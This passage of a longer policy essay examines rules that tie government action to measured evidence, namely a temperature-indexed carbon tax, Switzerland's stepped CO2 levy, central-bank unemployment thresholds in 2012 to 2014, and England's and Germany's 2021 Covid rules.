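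A carbon tax tied to temperature has an indicator but no threshold, because the rate changes with every new reading. Economists usually want a carbon tax to equal the harm from one more tonne of emissions, but nobody can observe that harm, which is spread over many decades. McKitrick's formal version of the rule, *A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities* (2011), starts from the fact that the process causing the harm also changes something people can measure. He derives a way to convert that measurement into a price close to the ideal one and lists assumptions under which the conversion works.

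Converting temperature into a tax rate still depends on a judgement about harm. The starting rate of $4.70 was close to the median damage estimate in a 2005 survey by the economist Richard Tol. Someone who thinks each degree of warming does ten times as much damage would want to multiply by 200 instead of 20, and temperature readings can't show which multiplier is right.

### Paying for better forecasts

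A firm planning a pulp mill cares less about this year's carbon tax than about the tax in ten or twenty years, when the mill is running at full capacity. To predict an ordinary carbon tax, the firm has to guess what politicians will do. McKitrick's rule ties the tax to temperature, so the firm has to predict the temperature instead. This gives it a reason to pay for an accurate climate forecast rather than believe an exaggerated one.

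McKitrick and the economist Elmira Aliakbari later studied how a market could produce such forecasts. McKitrick's *temperature indexed tax* explains that the government would auction certificates that each exempt the holder from the tax on one tonne of emissions in a particular future year. A certificate for 2045 would be worth whatever the tax turned out to be in 2045. Leaving aside interest and risk, a price of $16 would mean that buyers expected an anomaly of 0.8°C. A trader with good evidence that the anomaly would be 1.2°C could buy certificates at $16 and expect them to be worth $24, and these purchases would push the price towards the better forecast. Aliakbari and McKitrick show that the market's forecast would be unbiased, but that it would be certain to reflect all the available information only if there were a strong scientific consensus.

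In practice the price would also reflect traders' political forecasts. If traders expected a tax of $24 but saw an even chance that a future government would repeal it, the certificate would sell for about $12. An observer might then conclude that traders expected only 0.6°C of warming. The price could serve as a climate forecast only if traders trusted the law to last.

Some readers of the proposal doubted that anyone could make the forecasts. One commenter on the energy blog MasterResource pointed out that investors assess power plants over about 40 years, while temperatures are hard to predict more than five or ten years ahead. Another thought the tax would amount to compulsory gambling. McKitrick answered that if the climate is unpredictable, he would rather have a policy that makes everyone admit it.

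### Lag, natural variation and the choice of thermometer

Critics also argued that a tax tied to past temperatures would come too late, because emissions cause warming only after a delay. McKitrick replied that the tropical troposphere should give advance warning, because climate models predict that it warms earlier and more strongly than the surface. He also argued that investors would respond to an expected tax long before it arrived.

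The second reply works for a power station that will run for decades. It works much less well for emissions from cars and boilers that people already own, since someone deciding how far to drive this year has no reason to consider the tax in 2045. Econlib suggests tying the tax to the price in a futures market for the temperature indicator, so that expected warming would raise the tax at once. That would reduce the delay, but the tax would again depend on a forecast, this time from a market instead of officials.

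Temperatures also vary naturally from year to year, so McKitrick proposes averaging them over 12 to 36 months. With a three-year average, one year that is 0.3°C warmer than usual adds only $2 to the tax. Averaging does not help with natural variation that lasts longer. If natural cooling hid the warming trend for five years, the tax would end up $2 too low at the slowest projected rate of warming and $12 too low at the fastest. McKitrick replied that no policy can use information before it exists.

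The choice of indicator drew the most varied objections. McKitrick presented the tax at the House of Lords in July 2013, and The Register's *Hitch climate tax to the ACTUAL CLIMATE, says top economist* describes the discussion. Bryony Worthington, who helped to write Britain's Climate Change Act, suggested using Arctic ice melt. McKitrick said the Arctic was too small and its climate too variable. Chris Rapley, a former head of the British Antarctic Survey, asked why McKitrick did not use the oceans, which absorb 90 percent of the excess energy. McKitrick thought the oceans would respond too slowly.

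The satellite record was in dispute. In *Tropospheric Temperature Trends* (2011), the climate scientist Judith Curry drew attention to a history of the subject by Peter Thorne and colleagues, which has the phrase "ongoing controversy" in its title. According to McKitrick, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt objected that no temperature series was good enough for setting a tax. McKitrick replied that governments should then improve the data before imposing any climate policy. In 2007 the tax would have been $3.60 using only the UAH figure and $5.80 using only the RSS figure, so a law would have to specify whose data to use and what happens when a team revises its figures.

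A larger problem is that the indicator tests one prediction of the climate models and does not measure harm. McKitrick chose the tropical troposphere because the models predicted an especially strong greenhouse signal there. He reported that neither satellites nor weather balloons had yet found a statistically significant warming trend there, and that in most data sets the region had warmed less than the surface below. One possible explanation is that the models exaggerate warming everywhere. Another is that they are wrong about this region while the surface warms and the damage mounts, in which case the tax would stay low despite the damage. When McKitrick wrote of the tax that "If it doesn't go up, it shouldn't have", he assumed that this would not happen.

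### Who has to concede first

The economist Robert Murphy thought the two sides would never agree on a version of the tax, even if both were honest about their beliefs. He made this argument on MasterResource in January 2010, debated McKitrick in the comments, and reprinted part of the exchange in *When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises* (2010).

Murphy reasoned that sceptics will accept the tax only if it starts low. People who believe that each tonne does great harm would then expect years of emissions to be taxed at far less than the damage they cause. To win these people over, the tax would have to rise sharply at the first sign of warming, perhaps by a factor of 20. But then a natural warm spell could trigger a heavy tax even if the sceptics were right.

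Murphy gives the example of a tax that doubles when the temperature rises by 0.1°C and quintuples after another 0.1°C. The tax would go from $4.70 to $47, and a single year 0.6°C above normal would raise a three-year average by enough to cause the whole increase. A longer average would protect the sceptics better, but the other side would have to wait longer for the tax to rise.

Murphy then proposed the reverse of McKitrick's tax. It would start at $100 a ton, and the government would reduce it for every 1 percent by which tropospheric temperatures fell behind the forecasts of the IPCC's models. Sceptics who are sure that the models exaggerate should expect this tax to fall, but honest sceptics would still have a good reason to refuse it, because they would pay close to $100 a ton while waiting for the evidence to prove them right. People who fear rapid warming have a similar reason to refuse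 McKitrick's tax, which starts at $4.70 and would seem too low to them while they waited. Refusing either tax therefore does not show that someone is bluffing, although McKitrick had said that his would call everyone's bluff.

The starting rate can matter more than the evidence. Suppose that Murphy's tax falls in proportion to the shortfall in warming, and that the region warms by 0.08°C in a decade, the rate McKitrick reported, when the lowest forecast was 0.2°C. Warming would be 60 percent below the forecast, and Murphy's tax would be $40. Under McKitrick's formula, the same decade would raise the tax from $4.70 to $6.30. McKitrick's tax would take about forty years to reach $100 at the fastest projected rate of warming, and well over two hundred years at the slowest.

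McKitrick replied that Murphy was comparing the tax with an ideal policy that nobody could carry out. He argued that every climate policy must start from an uncertain estimate of harm, and that his was at least more likely than the others to move in the right direction afterwards. That is a fair defence of adjusting the tax to evidence, but it applies equally to Murphy's version, so it gives no reason to start low. In *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions* (2013), McKitrick gave a political reason for starting low, which is that people are unlikely to agree on a large tax.

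In 2007 he wrote that the best carbon tax rate was zero and that he liked the T3 tax partly because he thought it would end up there. He told Murphy that it was a "near approximation to doing nothing". The 2013 version raised the starting rate to about $10 but required governments to drop their other carbon regulations, such as efficiency standards and renewable energy programmes. People worried about warming would therefore have to accept a low tax and give up existing policies.

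McKitrick and Jamie Lee later modelled a vote on such a tax in *Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule* (2017). They found that the tax wins a majority however far apart people's beliefs about warming are, and that this result holds to some extent even if people vote dishonestly. The model assumes that each voter expects the tax to follow roughly the path they would choose. Murphy objects that someone who wants a high tax now wouldn't expect this.

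A low starting rate would not necessarily win over the sceptics either. Murphy had said that Rob Bradley, a contributor to the discussion, would accept the tax if it started low enough. Bradley replied that even a penny a ton was too much, and pointed out that the federal income tax had also started low, at 1 percent. Murphy doubted that Congress would cut a tax bringing in $100 billion a year, even if temperatures fell. McKitrick considered this irrelevant because politicians become attached to the revenue from any policy. McKitrick's point meets the objection for someone choosing between climate policies, but not for someone like Bradley, who would prefer to have none.

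### The Swiss CO2 levy

Switzerland's levy on heating oil, natural gas and other fossil heating fuels began as a compromise. In 2005 the Federal Council, the country's government, proposed a flat rate of 35 Swiss francs (CHF) per tonne of CO2. Parliament chose to introduce the levy in stages, and only if emissions had not fallen enough, as the Swiss government's *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008* (2007) explains. The government had expected the levy to cut emissions by 0.7 million tonnes in 2010, but lowered the estimate to 0.4 million because the levy had come late and in stages.

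The Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über die CO2-Abgabe* (2007) set the first three steps. A later ordinance, reproduced on droit-bilingue.ch, set the rest. Each threshold is a percentage of 1990 emissions from heating fuels.

| Year measured | Condition and new rate per tonne | Result | Rate that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Above 94%: CHF 12 | 95.4% | CHF 12 from January 2008 |
| 2007 | Above 90%: CHF 24 | Target met | CHF 12 stayed in force for 2009 |
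| 2008 | Above 86.5% (or above 85.75% in a later year): CHF 36 | 88.8% | CHF 36 from January 2010 |
| 2012 | Above 79%: CHF 60 | Target missed | CHF 60 from January 2014 |
| 2014 | Above 76%: CHF 72; above 78%: CHF 84 | Higher threshold exceeded | CHF 84 from January 2016 |
| 2016 | Above 73%: CHF 96; above 76%: CHF 120 | Only the lower threshold exceeded | CHF 96 from January 2018 |
| 2020 | Above 67%: CHF 120 | 69% | CHF 120 from January 2022 |

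This rule did not require people to agree about the climate, because Parliament had already set the emissions targets. The remaining question was whether the country could meet them without a higher levy. Anyone who thought voluntary measures would be enough could expect the levy to stay low. The indicator was also easier to use than McKitrick's, because it came from national fuel statistics and could respond within a year or two to what households and firms did. The Swiss government corrected the heating fuel figures for the weather so a mild winter would not look like progress.

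The rule took no account of why emissions fell. In 2007 heating fuel emissions dropped sharply, so the step to CHF 24 did not take effect. The Swiss government's *Greenhouse gas emissions declined significantly in 2007* (2009) gives rising oil prices as the likely main cause. In *Erfreuliche Beibehaltung der CO2-Abgabe auf bisherigem Niveau* (2008), the business federation economiesuisse welcomed the unchanged rate but rejected the official claim that the levy had caused the drop, since nobody had paid it until January 2008.

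The next step tested whether the government would follow through. Emissions in 2008 were above the threshold, so the levy was due to triple from CHF 12 to CHF 36 in the middle of a recession. In *Dreifache CO2-Abgabe* (2009), economiesuisse asked the government to postpone the rise, which it said would cost businesses and consumers CHF 600–700 million a year, but the rise went ahead. The later rise from CHF 60 to CHF 84 also went ahead, despite economiesuisse's objection that more than 3,000 firms had cut their emissions by over 25 percent.

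The government announced the last increase, to CHF 120, only a month after voters had rejected a revised CO2 law. According to Swissinfo, heating fuel emissions in 2020 were 31 percent below the 1990 level, short of the required 33 percent. The existing law remained in force, so the higher rate needed no new vote.

The mechanism stopped there because the *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* allowed the Federal Council to raise the levy only to CHF 120 when the country missed its targets. When parliament next revised the law, a minority wanted to raise the limit to CHF 180, as The Swiss Times' *Parliament backs new attempt to revise CO2 Act* reports, but both chambers kept it at CHF 120. The levy is still CHF 120, and missing a target no longer raises it. The Federal Council plans a new emissions trading system for later targets, according to Swissinfo.

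The Swiss rule contained only increases, so it doesn't settle Murphy's doubt that politicians would let a carbon tax fall. But its history gives some support to his concern about revenue. In 2007 the government promised to return all the money to the public and to businesses. It now returns two thirds, and the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 levy* lists building renovation, renewable energy and a technology fund among the uses for the rest.

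## Central banks replace calendar dates with unemployment thresholds, 2012–2014

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks announced how long they would keep interest rates near zero. Unlike the Swiss levy increases, these plans were not legally binding. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, at first gave dates. In December 2012 it tied the policy to an unemployment rate instead, and the Bank of England adopted a similar rule in August 2013. Either bank could change its rule at its next meeting, and by March 2014 both had announced replacements without an unemployment number.

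### Why promise anything at zero

A central bank normally fights a recession by cutting its short-term interest rate. The Fed could cut almost no further after December 2008, when it lowered its target to between 0 and 0.25 percent. It could still try to lower the rates that firms and home buyers pay, because lenders set long-term rates partly by where they expect the short-term rate to go. Suppose lenders expect a short-term rate of 0 for two years and 2 percent for the next three. Ignoring risk, a five-year loan then costs 1.2 percent a year. If the central bank convinces them that it will keep the rate at 0 for four years instead of two, the loan costs 0.4 percent a year. A promise to keep rates low has this effect only if it covers a period when the bank would normally have raised them. Such a promise is time-inconsistent, because once the recovery arrives, people have already borrowed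 and spent, and the bank would rather raise rates to contain inflation.

### Three dates in thirteen months

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Fed's interest rate, became more and more specific about how long rates would stay near zero, and then less so.

| Announced | How long rates would stay near zero |
|---|---|
| December 2008 | "For some time" |
| March 2009 | "For an extended period" |
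| August 2011 | At least through mid-2013 |
| January 2012 | At least through late 2014 |
| September 2012 | At least through mid-2015 |
| December 2012 | At least while unemployment is above 6.5% and projected inflation is no more than 2.5% |
| December 2013 | "Well past the time" unemployment falls below 6.5% |
| March 2014 | No unemployment number |

When the committee moved the date to "late 2014", it might have been promising extra support, or it might only have become more pessimistic about the economy. In the terms Campbell and colleagues introduced, the new date could be an Odyssean promise or a Delphic forecast of what the Fed itself would do.

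An announcement of low rates until late 2014 gives people a reason to spend now if they hear a promise to keep rates low during the recovery, because they then expect a boom, but a reason to save if they hear a forecast of a weak economy until then. Campbell and colleagues found evidence that professional forecasters tend to hear a forecast. They measured how far the committee's announcements between February 1994 and June 2007 changed the interest rates that traders expected, and compared these surprises with changes in economic forecasts. After an unexpected signal of higher rates, forecasters expected less unemployment and more inflation, the opposite of what standard theory predicts, apparently because they thought the Fed had noticed a strengthening economy before they had. By the same logic, a later date for low rates could convince people that the Fed had foreseen a weaker economy.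 The results for the crisis years pointed the same way but were too imprecise to be conclusive.

In a March 2012 interview with ABC News, which ForexLive reproduced, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke said that the late 2014 date was the Fed's best estimate and that the Fed had never issued a guarantee.

### The Evans rule

Charles Evans, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a co-author of the Campbell paper, wanted a stronger commitment that would also protect against inflation. In 2011 he proposed that the Fed keep rates near zero until unemployment fell below 7 percent or expected medium-term inflation rose above 3 percent. In the Chicago Fed's *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, he explained that central bankers are reluctant by temperament to promise low rates far into a recovery. A limit on inflation would make such a promise less risky for them.

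He illustrated the case with a mathematical model of the US economy. He set the model's expected interest rates to roughly match the "late 2014" guidance, ran three scenarios, and checked when each would cross one of his two thresholds.

| Scenario | Path of the economy | What the 7/3 rule would require |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Crosses neither line by the end of 2014 | Rates could stay near zero for longer than the date implied |
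| Households finish paying down debt sooner | Unemployment falls below 7% in the third quarter of 2012; inflation reaches 3% in late 2013 | Rates rise from late 2012 |
| The public expects higher inflation in the long run | Unemployment comes close to 7% without reaching it; inflation stays well below 3% | Rates stay near zero |

In the first scenario, the rule would support the economy for longer than the date would. In the second, the date would hold rates near zero for about two years longer than the rule. Evans did not model how people would act if they knew about the rule, so the exercise shows when the rule would end the commitment but not whether it would produce a better recovery. In the third scenario, unemployment began to move in a worrying direction without crossing either threshold, and Evans concluded that the Fed would also have to watch long-run inflation expectations.

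The committee adopted a more cautious version on 12 December 2012, by eleven votes to one. The Federal Reserve (2012) said it expected rates to stay near zero at least as long as three things held:

- unemployment was above 6.5 percent;
- the committee projected inflation one to two years ahead at no more than 2.5 percent, half a point above its goal;
- longer-term inflation expectations remained "well anchored".

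The Fed added that these thresholds were consistent with its earlier date, so the expected timing had not changed. But the public now had some idea of what would happen if the economy did better or worse than the Fed expected.

The inflation condition is itself a forecast. Government statisticians measure unemployment, but the committee makes its own inflation projection, so it supplies the evidence that can release it from its commitment. The Bank of England faced the same choice a few months later, and its *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) gives good reasons for looking ahead. Interest rates take time to affect prices, and current inflation can jump because of a tax rise or an increase in energy costs that will soon drop out of the figures. But the Bank also recognized that its inflation forecast depended partly on its estimate of unused capacity in the economy, so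 the forecast might give no warning if that estimate was wrong.

### A threshold that only opened a discussion

On the day of the announcement, Bernanke described 6.5 percent as the point at which the Fed would consider raising rates (The Washington Times, 2012). He repeated the point a year later, calling the numbers "thresholds, not triggers" and explaining that crossing one would not automatically lead to a rate rise (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference*, 2013).

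In the cattle example, the ports open when the country has gone twelve months without a case. The Fed, by contrast, would only be free to decide whether to raise rates when unemployment fell to 6.5 percent. It had committed not to raise them too early but had said little about when it would. The Bank of England considered a trigger but rejected it because no single indicator sums up the state of an economy. It accepted that guidance that leaves the bank more freedom may have less effect on what people expect.

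The Fed also probably hadn't promised anything it would later find hard to do. The committee wrote only that it "currently anticipates" low rates and that it would consider other information too. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen’s Press Conference* (2014), Janet Yellen, who succeeded Bernanke early that year, looked back on the choice of 6.5 percent and said that with unemployment above that level, the committee "wouldn't dream of raising" rates unless inflation were a significant concern. On her account, the Fed would have done the same without the threshold, which makes the threshold closer to a forecast than to the promise Evans had wanted.

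### Unemployment falls too fast

When the Fed began a new bond-buying programme in September 2012, many forecasters expected unemployment to stay near 8 percent throughout 2014. By November 2013 it was 7 percent. Employers had added about 2.9 million jobs, but Bernanke also pointed to a fall in the share of people working or looking for work, which he attributed partly to ageing and partly to discouragement.

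The unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding a job, because people who stop looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed. If 8 people in a workforce of 100 are unemployed and one gives up looking, the rate falls from 8 percent to about 7.1 percent. Unemployment was approaching the level at which the Fed would consider raising rates, but inflation was only about 1 percent, half the Fed's goal, which gave the Fed no reason to raise them.

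In December 2013 the committee added that it expected to keep rates near zero until "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. Steve Liesman, a CNBC reporter, asked Bernanke why the committee had not picked another number. Bernanke replied that unemployment was probably the best single indicator, but that below 6.5 percent the committee would also want to look at hiring, resignations, vacancies, long-term unemployment and wages. The committee could not express all of that as another unemployment rate. Many members expected unemployment to reach 6.5 percent around the end of 2014 and the first rate rise to come near the end of 2015.

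By the March 2014 meeting, unemployment was 6.7 percent, and the committee dropped its unemployment threshold. The Federal Reserve (2014) said it would assess "realized and expected" progress towards maximum employment and 2 percent inflation, using a wide range of information. It expected rates to stay near zero for "a considerable time" after its bond purchases ended. This was a return to the vaguer wording it had used before 2011. It said its policy intentions had not changed. Yellen told reporters that the threshold had been effective, but that the public now wanted to know how the Fed would decide once unemployment had fallen below it.

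Narayana Kocherlakota, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, cast the only vote against the change. In the bank's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014), he argued that the thresholds had worked well for fifteen months and that the committee should choose new ones. He proposed keeping rates near zero at least until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent, as long as the inflation outlook stayed below 2.25 percent and long-run inflation expectations stayed anchored, with an exception for risks to financial stability. He thought the vaguer wording would leave people uncertain about policy and suggest that the Fed would accept inflation below its goal.

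The Fed could have kept a numerical rule by adopting his proposal, but the rule would have been more demanding. In December 2013 committee members put the normal long-run unemployment rate between 5.2 and 5.8 percent, so a threshold of 5.5 percent could have required the Fed to hold rates near zero until the labour market was roughly back to normal.

### The Bank of England's seven percent

The Bank of England announced its rule in August 2013, soon after Mark Carney became governor. Its Monetary Policy Committee intended to keep Bank Rate, the Bank's main interest rate, at 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent. Unemployment was then 7.8 percent, and the Bank's staff thought it could fall to about 6.5 percent before pushing up inflation. The committee wanted to reconsider the rate when unemployment was between those two levels.

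Three "knockouts" could end the commitment early. The first applied if the committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be 2.5 percent or higher 18 to 24 months ahead. The others applied if medium-term inflation expectations were no longer anchored to the 2 percent target, or if a separate committee found that low rates posed a threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain. Members judged the inflation knockouts individually, so any member who thought one had been breached could vote to raise rates even if the majority disagreed.

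The Bank had considered giving a date, but objected that people couldn't tell from a date how it would respond to surprises, and that they might think it had broken its word if it changed the date.

The Bank of England chose unemployment partly because its committee members were unsure, and disagreed, about how far Britain's exceptionally weak output per worker would recover as demand picked up. If it recovered strongly, firms could produce more with the staff they had and unemployment would fall slowly; otherwise, firms would have to hire and it would fall quickly. Members could therefore expect different dates and still support the same threshold, just as the two people in the earlier one-year example could accept the same test.

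But the Bank of England also published a forecast of when unemployment would reach the threshold. Its *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) gave unemployment about an even chance of reaching 7 percent before the forecast period ended in the third quarter of 2016. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis noted on his blog Mainly Macro (2013) that the Bank had provided "a forecast of interest rates of sorts". Anyone could work out a date by combining the condition with the forecast, and that date depended on the question about productivity that the rule was supposed to leave open.

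Three months later the Bank brought that date forward by 18 months, according to City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*. The Herald reported that the Bank now expected unemployment to reach 7 percent around the end of 2014 if Bank Rate stayed at 0.5 percent, or around the third quarter of 2015 if rates rose as markets expected. When unemployment would reach the threshold therefore depended partly on how people expected the Bank to respond.

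Unemployment fell faster than even the new forecast had predicted. By February 2014 almost half a million more people had found work since the announcement, and the latest unemployment figure was 7.1 percent. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) records that the figure rose briefly to 7.2 percent, then fell to 6.9 percent in the three months to February. At that point the original guidance lapsed, with Bank Rate still at 0.5 percent. These movements in unemployment were within the margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points that the Bank had noted when it chose the indicator.

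The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) had already set out what would follow. The Bank undertook to use up the economy's spare capacity over the next two to three years while keeping inflation close to 2 percent. It estimated that spare capacity at 1 to 1.5 percent of national output. About half was the gap between actual unemployment and the level the Bank thought sustainable, which its staff had just lowered to between 6 and 6.5 percent. Most of the rest came from people who wanted to work longer hours.

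Six months earlier the Bank had rejected a closely related measure, the output gap, as an indicator for its rule, calling it unobservable, hard to explain and very uncertain. The new guidance relied on an estimate of the same kind, so outsiders could no longer check whether the Bank had reached the point at which it should act. *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* (Johnstone, 2014) reported that analysts found the policy confusing. In *Carney's forward guidance replaced by traditional policymaking*, the economist George Buckley argued that the Bank had given up a conditional commitment and returned to judging all the news as it arrived.

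The February guidance did fill one gap. *Turning forward guidance into 20:20 vision*, published in Central Banking, had criticized the August rule for not covering what would happen after the first rate rise. Borrowers could now expect gradual rises to a level well below the pre-crisis average of 5 percent.

### How markets responded to dates

When the Bank of England reviewed the research in August 2013, the Fed was the only other central bank to have tied its interest rate to explicit numerical thresholds, and it had done so for only eight months. The studies in the review therefore compare calendar dates with vaguer wording.

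Eric Swanson and John Williams measured how strongly US bond yields reacted to economic news. Between 2008 and 2010, yields on bonds with a year or more to run reacted about as strongly as they had before rates reached zero. Traders apparently still expected a rate rise within two to four quarters, even though the Fed had said rates would stay low for "an extended period". The reaction weakened markedly only from late 2011, around the time the Fed first gave a date for how long it expected to keep rates low. Dates may have had a strong effect on expectations, although the Fed was also buying bonds on a large scale. But a market that has stopped reacting to news will be slow to adjust if the date turns out to be wrong.

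Puneet Chehal and Bharat Trehan compared the Fed's vague wording of 2008 with Canada's April 2009 commitment to hold rates until the second quarter of 2010. The Canadian date moved expected interest rates at first, but the effect did not seem to last. Expected rates in the two countries also moved closely together both before and after the date the Canadian commitment was due to end. If that date had mattered much, Canadian rates should have behaved differently before and after it.

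The Bank concluded that traders generally allow for the chance that a central bank will change course before its stated date. They treat the date as conditional but have to guess the condition. An unemployment threshold replaces part of that guess with a published number.

Evidence on the thresholds themselves is weaker. Kocherlakota considered the Fed's thresholds highly effective at shaping market expectations, but he had been involved in the policy. In Britain, markets barely reacted when the Bank of England replaced its 7 percent guidance. Traders may have adjusted as unemployment fell, or stopped paying attention to the threshold.

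### Success or retreat?

*Outcome-Based Monetary Policy* (Evans, 2017) counts the thresholds and the bond purchases that began in September 2012 among the Fed's most successful moves. Both policies depended on economic results, so the Fed could wind them down sooner when unemployment fell faster than expected. On this view, dropping the unemployment threshold in March 2014 was a sign that the policy had worked. But the purchases had begun only three months before the thresholds, so the speed of the recovery cannot show how much the thresholds contributed.

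The opposite reading is that the Fed abandoned its rule just as it was about to matter. The Fed kept its word by not raising rates while unemployment was above 6.5 percent. But with inflation at about 1 percent, the committee had little temptation to raise rates early, so the episode provides almost no evidence about whether a central bank would honour a threshold under pressure.

The threshold was a worse guide to when rates would rise than the date it replaced. Unemployment fell below 6.5 percent in April 2014, a month after the Fed dropped the threshold, but the Fed did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 percent. The earlier guidance that rates would stay low "at least through mid-2015" was much closer. Inflation did not surge, but if it had, the threshold would have had the advantage because it would have allowed the Fed to raise rates, while a date would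 have led people to expect low rates.

The thresholds were more useful for reaching agreement. British policymakers who disagreed about productivity could all accept a 7 percent threshold while unemployment was well above it. When unemployment fell to that level, they had to decide how much spare capacity was left, and in May 2014 the Bank of England reported that its policy committee still held a range of views on this.

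## Lifting and imposing pandemic restrictions by test and threshold, 2021

In 2021 England and Germany tied Covid-19 restrictions to evidence. In February the UK government published a plan to end England's lockdown in four steps, with ministers judging four tests before each step. In April the German parliament passed a law that imposed a list of restrictions automatically wherever reported infections stayed above a fixed number. Ministers in England delayed the last step in June because infections were rising, then took it in July when infections were much higher. German officials did not have that discretion, and people there argued largely about whether the law used the right number.

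| Part | England's roadmap | Germany's emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Lockdown rules stay in force | Each state's own rules apply |
| Indicator | Vaccination, vaccine effectiveness, infections, new variants | Reported infections per 100,000 people over seven days, by district |
| Threshold | None stated | Above 100 on three consecutive days |
| Finder of fact | Ministers | No official judgement; the published count settles it |
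| Response | The next step of easing, across England | Listed restrictions in that district |
| Ending | The fourth step | Below 100 on five consecutive working days; the law itself expires on 30 June |

### Four tests without numbers

By mid-February 2021 the number of Covid patients in UK hospitals had fallen to about 20,000, from a peak of 39,000 in January, and more than 17 million people had received a vaccine. In the UK government's *COVID-19 Response − Spring 2021* (2021), ministers said they would take each step only if:

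1. the vaccination programme was continuing successfully;
2. evidence showed that vaccines were "sufficiently effective" in reducing hospital admissions and deaths;
3. infection rates did not risk a surge in admissions that would put "unsustainable pressure" on the National Health Service (NHS);
4. new variants of the virus had not fundamentally changed the government's assessment of the risks.

None of the tests had a threshold. The third was a forecast of how infections might later affect hospitals, and the fourth depended on the government's own opinion. Ministers therefore had to decide whether the roadmap's tests were met, whereas the German law used a trigger.

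The government could have set a threshold for Covid patients in hospital, because it knew that England's hospitals had coped, with great difficulty, with about 34,000 at the January peak. A threshold for infections would have been harder to choose in February, because vaccination would reduce the share of infections that led to hospital admission, and nobody knew how quickly. The government also expected cases, admissions and deaths to rise as it lifted the lockdown, so a rise alone could not count as failure.

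In a summary of the plan, the UK government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021), ministers promised to move to the next step only when they were "sure that it is safe", so restrictions would stay in place if the evidence was unclear.

### Five weeks between steps

The government left at least five weeks between steps so that it could see the effects of one before deciding on the next. It expected those effects to take about four weeks to show up in the data, and it wanted to give the public a week's notice of each step.

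| Step | Earliest date | Main changes | Date taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 March, with a second part on 29 March | Schools reopen; later, small groups can meet outdoors | 8 and 29 March |
| 2 | 12 April | Shops, hairdressers and gyms reopen; pubs serve outdoors | 12 April |
| 3 | 17 May | People from different households can mix indoors | 17 May |
| 4 | 21 June | Remaining limits on social contact end | 19 July |

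The plan did not follow this reasoning completely. Step 2 came five weeks after schools reopened but only two weeks after people could meet outdoors in groups, so the government had to decide on Step 2 with about a week of data on the effect of outdoor meetings. The risk was small, because the virus spreads much less easily outdoors.

The government's slogan was "data, not dates", but its plan also set an earliest date for each step, which bad data could delay but good data could not bring forward. The dates were much easier to repeat than the tests. When Robert Goodwill, a Conservative MP, explained the plan on his website, he gave 12 April, 17 May and 21 June as the earliest dates and mentioned that the tests would have to "continue to be met". His readers had no way to work out whether they would be. Pubs and couples planning weddings needed much more than a week's notice, so they had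 to plan around the dates. The first three steps each happened on the earliest possible day, and newspapers called 21 June "Freedom Day". The Bank of England had a similar problem in 2013, when it published a forecast alongside its unemployment threshold and people inferred a date from the two.

### The decision of 14 June

The Delta variant (B.1.617.2) was already spreading when the government took step 3. *Covid-19* (2021), published in The BMJ that same day, warned that more indoor mixing could speed up the variant's growth, especially where it was already rising fast, but acknowledged that many businesses were struggling to survive and that nobody wanted to wait longer. Eleven days later, *The UK's response to new variants* (2021), also in The BMJ, included a complaint that the government was releasing important data late, perhaps for political reasons. Ministers themselves judged whether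 the tests were met, so outsiders could check that judgement only if they saw the data in time.

The decision on step 4 was due on 14 June, four weeks after step 3 and a week before the earliest date for step 4. The government announced a delay of up to four weeks, to 19 July, in *Vaccination programme accelerated as Step 4 is paused* (Prime Minister's Office, 2021). The UK had about 8,000 new cases a day, rising by around 64 percent a week. Hospital admissions were rising by 50 percent a week in England as a whole and by 61 percent in the north-west.

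At these rates, cases would double in about ten days and admissions in about twelve. If cases had kept growing at 64 percent a week, they would have reached roughly 95,000 a day by 19 July. Admissions would have grown fivefold over the four-week delay. The announcement included only the growth rate of admissions, but the threat to hospitals also depends on the starting level, since a fivefold rise could mean going from 100 admissions a day to 500 or from 1,000 to 5,000.

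The Prime Minister's Office said the four tests "have not been met" but did not say which ones had failed. The first seems to have been met, since every adult would now be offered a first dose by 19 July, about two weeks ahead of plan. For the second test, the latest figures suggested that two doses of the Pfizer vaccine prevented up to 96 percent of hospital admissions from Delta, and two doses of AstraZeneca up to 92 percent. But many people had received only one dose, which gave much weaker protection. The case for delay therefore rested mainly on the third and fourth tests. Delta was 40 to 80 percent more transmissible than the Alpha variant, which had driven the winter wave, and admissions were rising.

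The government used the delay to shorten the gap between doses from twelve weeks to eight for people over 40. It also lifted the 30-person limit on weddings and wakes on 21 June, even though it had just found that the tests for further easing had not been met. Under a trigger, it could have carried out one part of the step alone only if the rule allowed for it.

Conservative MPs who opposed further restrictions accused the government of changing its criteria. They were partly right, because the original tests did not require any particular share of adults to have had two doses, and second doses were now the main reason for waiting. But under the fourth test a new variant could change the plan, and Delta was a new variant. The roadmap therefore allowed for the delay, but nobody could have used it to predict the delay or to say how many second doses would be enough to end it.

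### Taking the step on 19 July

By the time England took step 4, the UK was recording more than 40,000 cases a day, over five times as many as in mid-June. The UK government acknowledged that cases were "increasing rapidly" and that a third wave was under way. In the document it published in July to explain the decision, it gave no figures for cases or hospital admissions and did not go through the four tests. It also did not say there whether admissions had stabilised as more people got vaccinated, as it had predicted in June.

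Vaccination was the main change in favour of easing. By 10 July the NHS had given 7 million more doses, about half of them second doses, and the government expected to have offered two doses to two thirds of adults by 19 July. Infections could therefore rise while the danger to hospitals fell, and a government that applied the third test sensibly might reach opposite conclusions in June and July.

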